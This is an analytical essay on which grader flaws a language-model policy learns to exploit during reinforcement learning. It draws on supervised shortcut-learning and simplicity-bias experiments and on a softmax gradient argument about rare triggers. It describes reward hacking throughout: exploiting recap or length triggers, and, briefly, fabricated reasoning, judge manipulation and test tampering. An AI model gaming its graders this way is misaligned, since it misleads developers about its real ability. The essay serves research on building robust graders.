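# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias as predictors of which grader flaws a policy learns

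## Graders, their mistakes and the idea of a shortcut

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples of correct answers. The model produces an output, a procedure called the grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and written replies. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The grader may be a rule that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a program, a reward model (a network that estimates how much a person would like an answer), or a second language model that judges the output.

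Graders make mistakes, and a policy learns to exploit only some of them. In some training runs, the policy finds a pattern that the grader wrongly rewards and ends up producing it nearly every time. Other mistakes, though at least as common at the start, have no visible effect on the final policy. People who build graders would like to predict which mistakes a policy will learn to exploit. Research on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, has studied the similar question of which feature a network will rely on when several predict the label. If the answers carry over, people could use them before training to sort a grader's flaws by how likely a policy is to exploit them.

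### How a score becomes a change in the policy

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a simple grader with two equally weighted rules. One checks whether the final answer, which the model must write in a specified format, is correct. The other checks whether the model has put its reasoning between designated tags. The developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed reward hacking with them in large-scale training. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score without getting better at the task.

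A common algorithm for turning such scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the current policy generates a group of outputs, and the grader gives each output *i* a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers to a prompt pass with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. In general, if a share p of the group passes, a passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as passes become rare. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs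 per question. In a group that size, a single pass would have an advantage of nearly +8. If all the answers pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how an output's value compares with those of other outputs for the same prompt, so a mediocre answer gains probability if the policy's other attempts scored worse. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current methods treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can guarantee that it is. It notes that about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps labelled by well-trained annotators. A grader's mistake that lifts an answer above the group mean therefore has the same effect on the policy as a correct solution.

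### Mistakes a policy can learn and mistakes it cannot

The true reward is the score that a correct grader would give. A false positive is a bad output that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a good output that it does not reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives everyday examples of both. A string-matching checker may mark "0.5" wrong when the answer key has "1/2", which is a false negative. Some language-model judges approve a response that is just a single colon, which is a false positive.

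Errors of each kind can be random or systematic, and this distinction matters most for training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that is independent of the prompt and the output, given the output's true reward, as if the grader reached the right verdict and then tossed a weighted coin to decide whether to reverse it. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the output. For example, the grader might pass any answer that contains a certain keyword, or any number close enough to the right one. The property of the output that sets off the error is its trigger.

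Random errors weaken the training signal without bending it. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that pass) and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate (the share of good outputs that fail). A bad output then earns ρ⁺ on average and a good one earns 1 − ρ⁻. Subtracting the group mean removes what the two have in common, and, as Gupta and Joshi set out, what remains is the correct signal multiplied by

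J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.85, so good answers still come out ahead by 85% of the proper margin, before division by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal again. The wording of a bad answer doesn't affect its chance of passing. A bad answer that passes by luck becomes somewhat more likely at that step, but similar bad answers fail 95% of the time, so over many samples the only consistent push is towards better answers.

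The effects of systematic false positives accumulate during training. Suppose the grader passes every bad answer that contains a certain phrase. Whenever such an answer appears in a group where others fail, the update makes the phrase more likely. Because the phrase earns reward on many prompts, these updates add up, and later groups contain the phrase more often. The false-positive rate therefore rises during training, whereas under random errors it stays at its initial level. Systematic false negatives become less frequent instead. If a grader rejects correct answers in one notation, the policy learns to use another, and the false-negative rate falls.

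Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues built an example where this condition mostly fails, using a grader for arithmetic problems that wrongly passed any output whose length fell inside a chosen interval. In most versions the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3, and the policy improved much as it did under random errors, though later than with a correct grader. With some of the wider intervals, the rate rose to around 0.5. An interval near 300 also gave consistently higher rates than the others, and 300 is roughly the output length the policy converged to under a correct grader. So the policy made most use of the length flaw when the interval was near the length it would have reached without the flaw. These results cover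 one family of flaws in a small set of runs, but they suggest that whether a flaw is exploitable depends partly on the policy and not only on the grader.

### Shortcuts in supervised learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard statement of the idea that a network learns what is easy for it rather than what its designers intended. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In its toy example, a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or using position. People use shape, but the network, a plain one with three fully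 connected layers, learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures that kept the arrangement and no better than guessing on pictures that did not.

According to a footnote to this experiment, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. The data would have been the same, and position would have predicted the label just as well. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the learner, and Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the combination of architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

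Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple functions of the input when more complex ones fit as well or better. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), when every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one, even with 249 complex features available.

Geirhos and colleagues already count reward hacking as shortcut learning, and cite a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. This classification is reasonable, but it doesn't predict anything by itself, because one can call any flaw a "shortcut" after a policy has learned it. A useful theory has to identify the flaw before the policy learns it.

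### Three flaws with the same error rate

Suppose a grader scores written answers to difficult questions, and its makers audit it on a fixed collection of bad answers from many authors. They find three flaws, each of which makes the grader pass 5% of the bad answers. The grader passes any answer that ends in a bulleted recap. It also passes an arbitrary set of texts that have nothing in common, as if it computed a checksum of each answer and let through one value in twenty. Finally, it passes arguments with a gap that only an expert would notice. Because the three flaws have the same error rate in the audit, that rate can't be used to predict which of them a policy will learn.

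The recap flaw seems the most likely one for a policy to learn. A recap takes a few lines, can follow an answer to any question, and is something many language models write unasked. If all eight answers in the group above are bad and two end in a recap, those two pass, each with an advantage of +1.73, and training makes recaps more common.

The arbitrary set is systematic by definition, because the same text always gets the same verdict. However, it behaves almost exactly like a random error for a policy that rarely writes the same text twice. One twentieth of the policy's bad answers pass, but they share no feature that could carry over to the next prompt, so the policy could gain from this flaw only by memorising particular texts one at a time. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) study a supervised counterpart in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, using images of handwritten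 digits that carry small watermarks from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks help to predict the label, but a network must memorise each pattern separately to use them. Their theory predicts that the network won't use them until it has enough data to make memorising them worthwhile.

It is harder to predict how often a policy will trigger the expert-gap flaw. A weak policy fails in cruder ways and will seldom write an argument that is sound except for one subtle step. A strong policy may write many such arguments, and they could be the most common form of its bad answers. Because these arguments resemble good ones in most respects, training that improves the policy's reasoning may also make them more frequent.

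### The prediction and its rivals

Applied to reinforcement learning, shortcut research suggests that policies learn to exploit grader flaws whose triggers are easy to produce, already present in the policies' outputs, and correlated with reward. The first and third conditions correspond to what researchers call availability and predictivity in supervised learning. Reinforcement learning adds the second because a policy earns reward only for what it writes, whereas a labelled dataset contains the same features whatever the network does.

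"Correlated with reward" can refer to the training reward or the true reward. The trigger of a false positive correlates with the training reward by construction, and this is true of both the recap and the expert gap. Flaws differ in how the trigger correlates with the true reward. If answers that contain the trigger also tend to be better than the policy's other answers to the same prompt, genuine successes reinforce the trigger along with the false ones. Egashira and colleagues call the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger its conditional advantage. The trigger's initial frequency is the share of outputs that contain it before training.

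One rival view is that how easy a flaw is to learn affects only when a policy finds it, and that enough training finds any flaw. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give this view mathematical support in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal worth but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Imperfect graders almost never meet either condition. But Skalse and colleagues deliberately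 assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes, so their theorem shows that a harmful improvement in score exists but leaves open whether any actual training run reaches it.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, go further and present reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimising a capable policy against a simplified score. In their account, policies begin with surface features such as length and flattery, which are easier to produce than better reasoning, and move on to fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge and tampering with the tests as the pressure increases. This order matches the shortcut prediction. The disagreement is over whether the harder-to-exploit flaws merely come later or never appear within any run that a developer would pay for. Marty and colleagues' theory of supervised learning gives some support to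 the view that they come later. In it, a learner minimises the length of its rule plus a penalty for poor predictions that grows with every example, so a complicated rule eventually wins if it predicts better. A policy, though, must generate its own examples, and more training does not help it learn to exploit a flaw whose trigger it never samples.

On the other rival view, the error rate is what matters. This is nearly correct for random errors, because J depends only on the two rates. Egashira and colleagues cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who argue that training tolerates up to 40% randomly flipped labels with little loss, and Rad and colleagues (2026), in whose analysis the policy learns when J is positive and collapses when it is negative. The dispute is over whether the same figures apply to systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues report that a policy can collapse even when the false-positive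 rate is very low at the start, and Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

The three positions lead to different predictions about the imagined grader. If the rate of a flaw determines how much damage it does, the grader's flaws should all do equal damage. If a policy finds every flaw given enough training, it should be exploiting all of them by the end of a long run, including the memorised texts. On the shortcut view, the recap should spread early, the arbitrary set should stay at about 5% of bad answers, and exploitation of the expert gap should depend on how capable the policy is.

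## Supervised experiments on which cue a network adopts

The shortcut prediction rests on the claim that when several features predict a label in supervised learning, which ones a network learns to use depends partly on how easy they are to extract. To test this, experimenters need data in which two features, or cues, predict the label, and in which they can make one cue easier to extract or more reliable without changing anything else. Most of the experiments use artificial data because ordinary photographs don't allow this control. Nobody knows exactly how often the sky behind a bird agrees with the label "bird", or how hard the bird itself is for a network to detect.

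### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. They generate each training example in two stages, which lets them vary each property independently.

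The first stage fixes predictivity. The label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, a program draws two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres at yμ_s and yμ_c. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, so the predictivity of feature *i* is

ρᵢ = P(y = sign of zᵢ)

and it rises as the centre moves away from zero. A centre at 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a centre at 1.04 gives 85%.

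The second stage fixes availability. The program multiplies each hidden number by a random direction wᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and by an amplification αᵢ, then adds the two results to make the input:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

A larger α gives the feature a bigger share of the input, much as a large object fills more of a photograph, but does not change how often the feature's sign is right. In further experiments, the program first passes a feature through several random nonlinear layers, which the network must learn to undo.

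Some use of the shortcut is correct, since both numbers carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which linear discriminant analysis gives for data of this kind. In their main experiments, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. When the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. After training, they record the network's outputs on 900 inputs that cover a grid of hidden values. Reliance on the shortcut is how closely those outputs follow the sign of z_s, minus how closely they follow the sign of z_c. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. It is zero for a network that weights the two features optimally, and its largest possible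 value is 1.

When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, the networks preferred the one with more amplification. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and in one such case the bias was 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias when the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the amplification of the core feature. Networks with only linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

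The same pattern appeared with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable cue. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, and held the bird's predictivity at 99%. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on test images where bird and background disagreed fell steeply, and much further than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

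They also derive the direction of the bias for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and centre, αᵢμᵢ. Taken literally, this means that the ReLU network favours a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% over a core feature with 90% once the shortcut has 1.24 times the amplification. But the derivation assumes that the hidden numbers barely spread around their centres, in which case both features would almost never be wrong. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in a real network.

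### How much accuracy a network gives up for an easier cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature alone allows. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in seven bands along a line, the boundary needs six.

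One of their datasets combines a one-piece feature with many seven-band features. The one-piece feature is noisy: for 10% of the examples its value falls at random around the boundary, so it is right 95% of the time. Every seven-band feature is right 100% of the time. To find out which features a trained network uses, they shuffled a group of features across the examples, which destroys any link between that group and the label, and measured accuracy again. Shuffling the noisy feature reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while shuffling the seven-band features had no effect. The networks scored about 95% on new data, although networks of the same size scored 100% when the noisy feature was absent from the training set. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

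Training accuracies in this experiment lie between 98% and 99.9%, although the noisy feature can account for only 95%. The networks evidently fitted most of the remaining training examples in a way that did not help on new data, probably by memorising them. They had the capacity to learn a rule that covered every example, but they kept the simple rule and fitted its exceptions separately.

Shah and colleagues found an equally strong preference using images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four image networks classified by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicle alone.

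Other experiments show that networks switch to a harder cue once the easy one becomes unreliable enough. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an easy cue that a single linear layer can read. The other half carried a harder cue based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds and which no linear layer can compute. The harder cue agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout, and they varied the easier cue's agreement between 50% and 100%. The network used the harder cue when the easier one was close to chance. By the time the easier cue reached 80% agreement, the network relied on it instead, even though it disagreed with the label twice as often as the harder cue.

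Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used small black-and-white images of three classes. The easy cue was whether the dots were distributed evenly, towards the centre or towards the corners. The hard cue was a code of three symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. A network trained on images in which both cues were always valid scored 96% on images with only the dots and 33%, which is chance level, on images with only the symbols. They then put the wrong dot pattern in 23% of the training images. The network now learned both cues, scoring 77% on dots alone and 85% on symbols alone.

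These results don't give a single error rate at which networks start learning a harder, more reliable cue. An error rate of 5% in the easy cue was not enough to make networks learn seven-band features that were never wrong, while 23% was enough to make them learn a code of symbols. The networks differed, as did the difficulty of the harder cues. Across the experiments, ranking features by predictivity or availability alone would sometimes mispredict which one a network learns.

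### Why the easier cue gets ahead

A small calculation shows how size can beat reliability early in training. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Cue A has size 3 and agrees with y 90% of the time, so its value is 3y in nine cases out of ten and −3y in the tenth. Cue B has size 1 and always agrees, so its value is y. A linear model predicts

f = w_A x_A + w_B x_B

and training minimises half the average squared error, ½(y − f)². The best possible weights are 0 for A and 1 for B, because B alone reproduces the label exactly.

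Both weights start at zero, and the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its cue and the label. This average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for A and 1 for B, so after one step with learning rate η the weights are 2.4η and η. Each cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its size, which is 7.2η for A and η for B, so the unreliable cue contributes 7.2 times as much as the perfect one. A's size counts twice, once in the gradient and again when the weight multiplies the input, so it increases A's contribution by a factor of 9, while A's errors reduce it only to 0.8 of that.

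With η = 0.01, A's contribution peaks at 0.66 after about 35 steps, when B's is 0.17. If training stopped there, the model would follow A on every example and be wrong 10% of the time. B's contribution overtakes A's after about 160 steps, and from then on the model classifies every example correctly. A's weight eventually returns to zero.

Neural tangent kernel theory generalises this calculation. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that training fits independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. After training time t, the share of the error left along an eigenfunction is e^(−ηλt). In the two-cue example, the eigenvalues are 9.66 and 0.34. The eigenfunction with the larger eigenvalue consists almost entirely of cue A, and the error along it shrinks 29 times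 as fast as the error along the other.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this account to data in which most examples share a shortcut. They model the training set as clusters, such as a large cluster of waterbirds over water and a small one of waterbirds over land. Large clusters produce large eigenvalues, so a linear network learns their features first.

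A head start alone wouldn't explain the experiments, because in the two-cue example the shortcut fades. Lim and colleagues also show how it can last. For a linear network at its optimum, and clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, the weight on a cluster's direction is

w = π / (σ² + π)

in absolute value, where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within the clusters. Take one cluster with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%. If σ² is 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. If σ² is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, almost equal. So when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as real photographs do, the majority feature keeps most of its lead however long training lasts. Lim and colleagues add a caution for clusters whose centres have unequal lengths: a longer centre speeds up learning but can lower the final weight,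 so the eigenvalues don't always reveal what a fully trained network relies on.

In nonlinear networks, learning the easy cue can also keep the network from learning others, because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, generates very little gradient from examples that the network already classifies with confidence. Hermann and colleagues cite Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), who analysed how networks trained on this loss can learn some predictive features and miss others. Shah and colleagues prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with two perfectly predictive features, one simple and one with three bands. After a few training steps, the test error is close to zero, but the weights on the banded feature have hardly moved from their random starting values.

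Two papers extend this theory, which had covered only a narrow range of cases. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier experiments had to use partly synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with one hidden layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the common assumption that a straight line can separate the classes. They prove that, early in training, the features of a network with small starting weights gather around a few directions, however many hidden units it has. On data with an exclusive-or pattern, the bias towards simple features grows stronger later in training, which casts doubt on the idea that a network always moves from simple features to complex ones if it has enough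 time.

### Errors that have no pattern

All these experiments concern cues that recur across many examples. Random labelling errors share no such cue, and networks fit them late in training. Large networks are still able to fit them. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard training can make a network reproduce entirely random labels.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) showed that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with part of the data replaced by noise. Even with this noise, accuracy on clean validation data was high early in training. Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, could slow memorisation without preventing the network from learning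 the real patterns.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains why networks learn shared patterns before noise by how gradients add up. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while noisy examples push in conflicting directions and largely cancel. If 1,000 examples each push a weight by one unit, the total is 1,000 when they all push the same way, but typically around 32, the square root of 1,000, when each pushes up or down at random. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts a more exact version for deep linear networks, in which training learns the strongest correlations between input and output first and the noise last.

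Of the imagined grader's three flaws, only the arbitrary set of texts resembles random labels. A network in a supervised experiment can eventually memorise such a set because it sees the same examples repeatedly. Arpit and colleagues, for example, trained networks on MNIST for up to 1,000 passes over the data.

### Measuring availability without circular reasoning

Availability can explain which cue a network adopts only if researchers can measure it without first seeing what the network learned. If a researcher concludes that the background was more available because the trained network relies on it, the conclusion doesn't explain that reliance, since the researcher would have concluded the same about any cue the network used.

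Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify, which defines the cause by its effect. In the Waterbirds experiment, they first infer that the background is more available because the network overuses it. They then support this inference by shrinking the background or removing its colour and finding, as predicted, that the network uses it less. Lim and colleagues propose a numerical measure, the alignment between a labelling of the data and the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. But they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so the result shows that what the network learned aligns with the kernel, not that someone could have identified the shortcut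 beforehand. They also report that the measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

One way around the problem is to measure the network before it trains on the task. Hermann and Lampinen did this with pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They froze image networks with random weights and trained a single linear layer to read each property from the networks' internal activations. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They next trained networks on data in which two of the properties predicted the label equally well. Colour came to dominate shape, and shape came to dominate texture, as the measurements before training had predicted. In some cases the losing property became harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. However, the image experiments measured what could be read from the trained networks, not directly which property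 determined their answers. Hermann and Lampinen did test the answers in experiments with bit strings, and the networks again relied more on the cue that was easier to read before training.

Wolnitza and Dellen instead measured how long a network takes to learn each cue alone. The dot patterns took about 95 passes over the data and the symbols about 849. When both cues were present, training finished in about 46 passes, and the network had learned only the dots. Training on isolated cues takes more compute than reading cues from an untrained network, but it measures learning directly.

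Developers usually start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and that text affects which features the model learns easily. Lovering and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring how easily a feature can be extracted from such a model before any training on the new task. They used a technique from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), in which a small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict the feature from the model's internal representations. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values with the probe's help. It is lower when the representations show the feature plainly, because the probe then learns from few examples. A feature that takes many examples to learn needs more bits, even if the probe eventually predicts it perfectly.

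*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports this calculation for the small language model GPT-2, following the procedure of Lovering and colleagues. To score the spurious feature, the probe must distinguish texts that contain only that feature from texts that contain neither. To score the target feature, it must distinguish texts that contain both from texts that contain only the spurious one. Each comparison thus varies one feature and holds the other fixed. The spurious score is then divided by the target score, and a ratio below 1 means that the spurious feature is easier to extract. Across six pairs of features in a sentiment task, the ratio ranged from 0.19 (171 bits for the spurious feature and 907 for the target) to 5.64 (897 bits and 159). In three of the six pairs, the spurious feature was not the easier one to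 extract.

*MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, accepts this kind of score as a predictor of shortcut learning. It cites earlier work in which the ease of extracting gender from a language model predicted how much gender bias the model showed in two tasks, one of which was classifying biographies by occupation.

Such scores don't transfer safely from one network to another. The study that has scores for GPT-2, for example, has none for the larger version of the model, because the researchers' hardware was too limited to compute them. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, note that probing has produced paradoxical results and drawn extensive criticism. Using a revised method, they find that fastText's simple word representations suit the learner better than those of the much more elaborate BERT for some tasks, so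 a more capable model does not make every feature more available.

Which features are simple for a network also depends on its architecture, as the example of the stars and moons showed, and some researchers have designed units that make a network prefer complex functions. A list of "simple" features that holds for all networks is therefore unlikely to exist. Researchers would have to test the policy itself, before reinforcement learning begins, to learn which features are simple for it.

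### A test with complexity fixed in advance

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) reports a large set of experiments on features built to have a set difficulty. Each feature consists of d bits. A hidden rule selects half of them, and the feature's value is their parity, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Changing any selected bit reverses the value, so a learner that has found most but not all of the selected bits still has no information about the label. There are 20 possible selections for 6 bits, 924 for 12 bits and 12,870 for 16 bits. Paren treats features with more bits as less available, and sets predictivity by making the feature disagree with the label in a chosen share of examples.

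He compares two kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads the bits as a sequence and uses attention to combine information from different positions. With a single feature that was always right, the MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000, within 10,000 training steps. Parities of more bits were always harder to learn for both architectures.

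Transformers did better when the feature often disagreed with the label, whereas MLPs tended to memorise the noisy examples but did better on long parities. The same change in bit length or noise therefore affects the two architectures differently, which supports the objection that availability depends on both the feature and the network. However, the ordering by length was the same for both, so a measure fixed in advance was still somewhat informative across architectures.

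The experiment closest to those by Hermann and colleagues compares two parities as cues for the label. One always had 8 bits and agreed with the label 85% of the time. The other had between 6 and 12 bits and agreed between 50% and 100% of the time. Paren arranged the errors so that whenever the more predictive parity was wrong, the less predictive one was wrong too, so a network could gain nothing by combining them. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive parity in every combination, even when it was the longer one. The transformer also needed a number of training steps that grew with the amount of data.

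This result is evidence against a strong version of simplicity bias, in which an easier cue permanently keeps a network from learning a better one. It also fits poorly with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks ignored the seven-band features. One difference is that the harder features in those experiments could remove only a 5% error rate, and the networks could memorise most of the examples that the easier features got wrong. In Paren's data the weaker feature was wrong at least 15% of the time whenever the longer one was the better choice, and 80,000 examples are harder to memorise than a few thousand.

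The outcome changed when Paren combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. Trained for 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet usually failed to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more. They did better when the weak features had only 2 bits each and were therefore most available, failing only once the strong feature had 14 bits or more. The failure resembles shortcut learning, but availability alone does not explain it, since the most available weak features should then have done the most harm. Perhaps shorter features did less harm because they contained fewer irrelevant bits from which a network could memorise the examples, but Paren does not test this. Giving the networks fresh examples at every step improved the MLP's results but often made the transformer's worse.

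Too little training can make a learnable feature look unlearnable. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity and 10,000 steps, the transformer got only 50.6% of its training data right, barely better than chance. With 100,000 steps, it reached 100% on both training and test data. At 22 bits, however, a transformer trained on 240,000 examples for 300,000 steps reached only 77% on its training data.

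Paren's networks are tiny by current standards, and he did not match the two architectures in size. At the same width setting, the transformer has about 35 times as many parameters. The architectures also differ in learning rate and regularisation, so the contrast between them may not be due to architecture alone. The comparisons within each architecture are more reliable. They show that bit length strongly affected whether a network learned a feature within its budget. Among features short enough to learn, however, a network with enough data and training used the one that predicted the label better.

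## How learning from reward differs from learning from labels

In supervised experiments on cue choice, both cues are in the input from the first example, and the network only has to use them. A policy's input doesn't contain the feature that a flawed grader rewards. If a grader wrongly passes answers that end in a recap, for example, the training prompts contain no recaps, and the policy must write one before it can be rewarded for it. This makes little difference for a feature that the policy already writes often, but it can determine whether the policy ever learns to exploit a rare one.

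### Why a rare trigger grows slowly

Picture the policy as choosing among a few behaviours, such as answering with the trigger and answering without it. A softmax gives each behaviour b a number θ_b, called its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(b) = exp(θ_b) / Σₐ exp(θₐ)

If behaviour b earns r(b) on average, the policy's mean reward is R̄ = Σₐ p(a) r(a). A small increase in θ_b raises p(b) at the rate p(b)(1 − p(b)) and lowers the probability of every other behaviour a at the rate p(a)p(b). Adding up the effects on the mean reward gives

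∂R̄/∂θ_b = p(b) × (r(b) − R̄)

When a policy learns from reward, the logit of a behaviour b moves at a rate equal to p(b), the probability that the policy tries it, times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The update is therefore small for behaviours the policy rarely tries. With labels, cross-entropy moves the logit of the correct label b at the rate 1 − p(b), so the update is largest when the network gives that label almost no probability.

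Suppose a policy's answers are correct 20% of the time and an output with the trigger always earns a reward of 1. If 10% of outputs contain the trigger, the mean reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The gradient on the trigger's logit is the trigger's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean, or 0.10 × 0.72 = 0.072. If only 1 output in 10,000 contains the trigger, that excess rises to 0.80, but the gradient falls to about 0.00008, 900 times smaller. With labels, the two gradients would be 0.90 and 0.9999.

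The gap also takes a long time to close, because a trigger that grows slowly stays rare. If the policy follows the exact gradient and its accuracy stays at 20%, the rare trigger takes about 750 times as long as the common one to reach half of all outputs. At a learning rate where the common trigger gets there in 20 steps, the rare one would take about 15,000.

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so a rare trigger is reinforced by a few large updates instead of steady small ones, and whether it becomes common depends partly on luck. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 outputs a step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. A trigger that stayed at 1 in 10,000 would appear about 13 times, and more than 97% of the steps would not contain it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a lone passing answer in a group of four an advantage of 1.73 however rare it is, but this reinforces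 the trigger only in groups where it appears.

A common behaviour that earns almost as much reward as the best one can also delay learning of the best one. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) simulate a choice among three behaviours with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. By the formula, the logit of the second behaviour at first rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one, because the policy samples it five times as often. In the simulation, ordinary policy gradient moved toward an inferior behaviour and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) points out that the best behaviour may even lose probability for a while.

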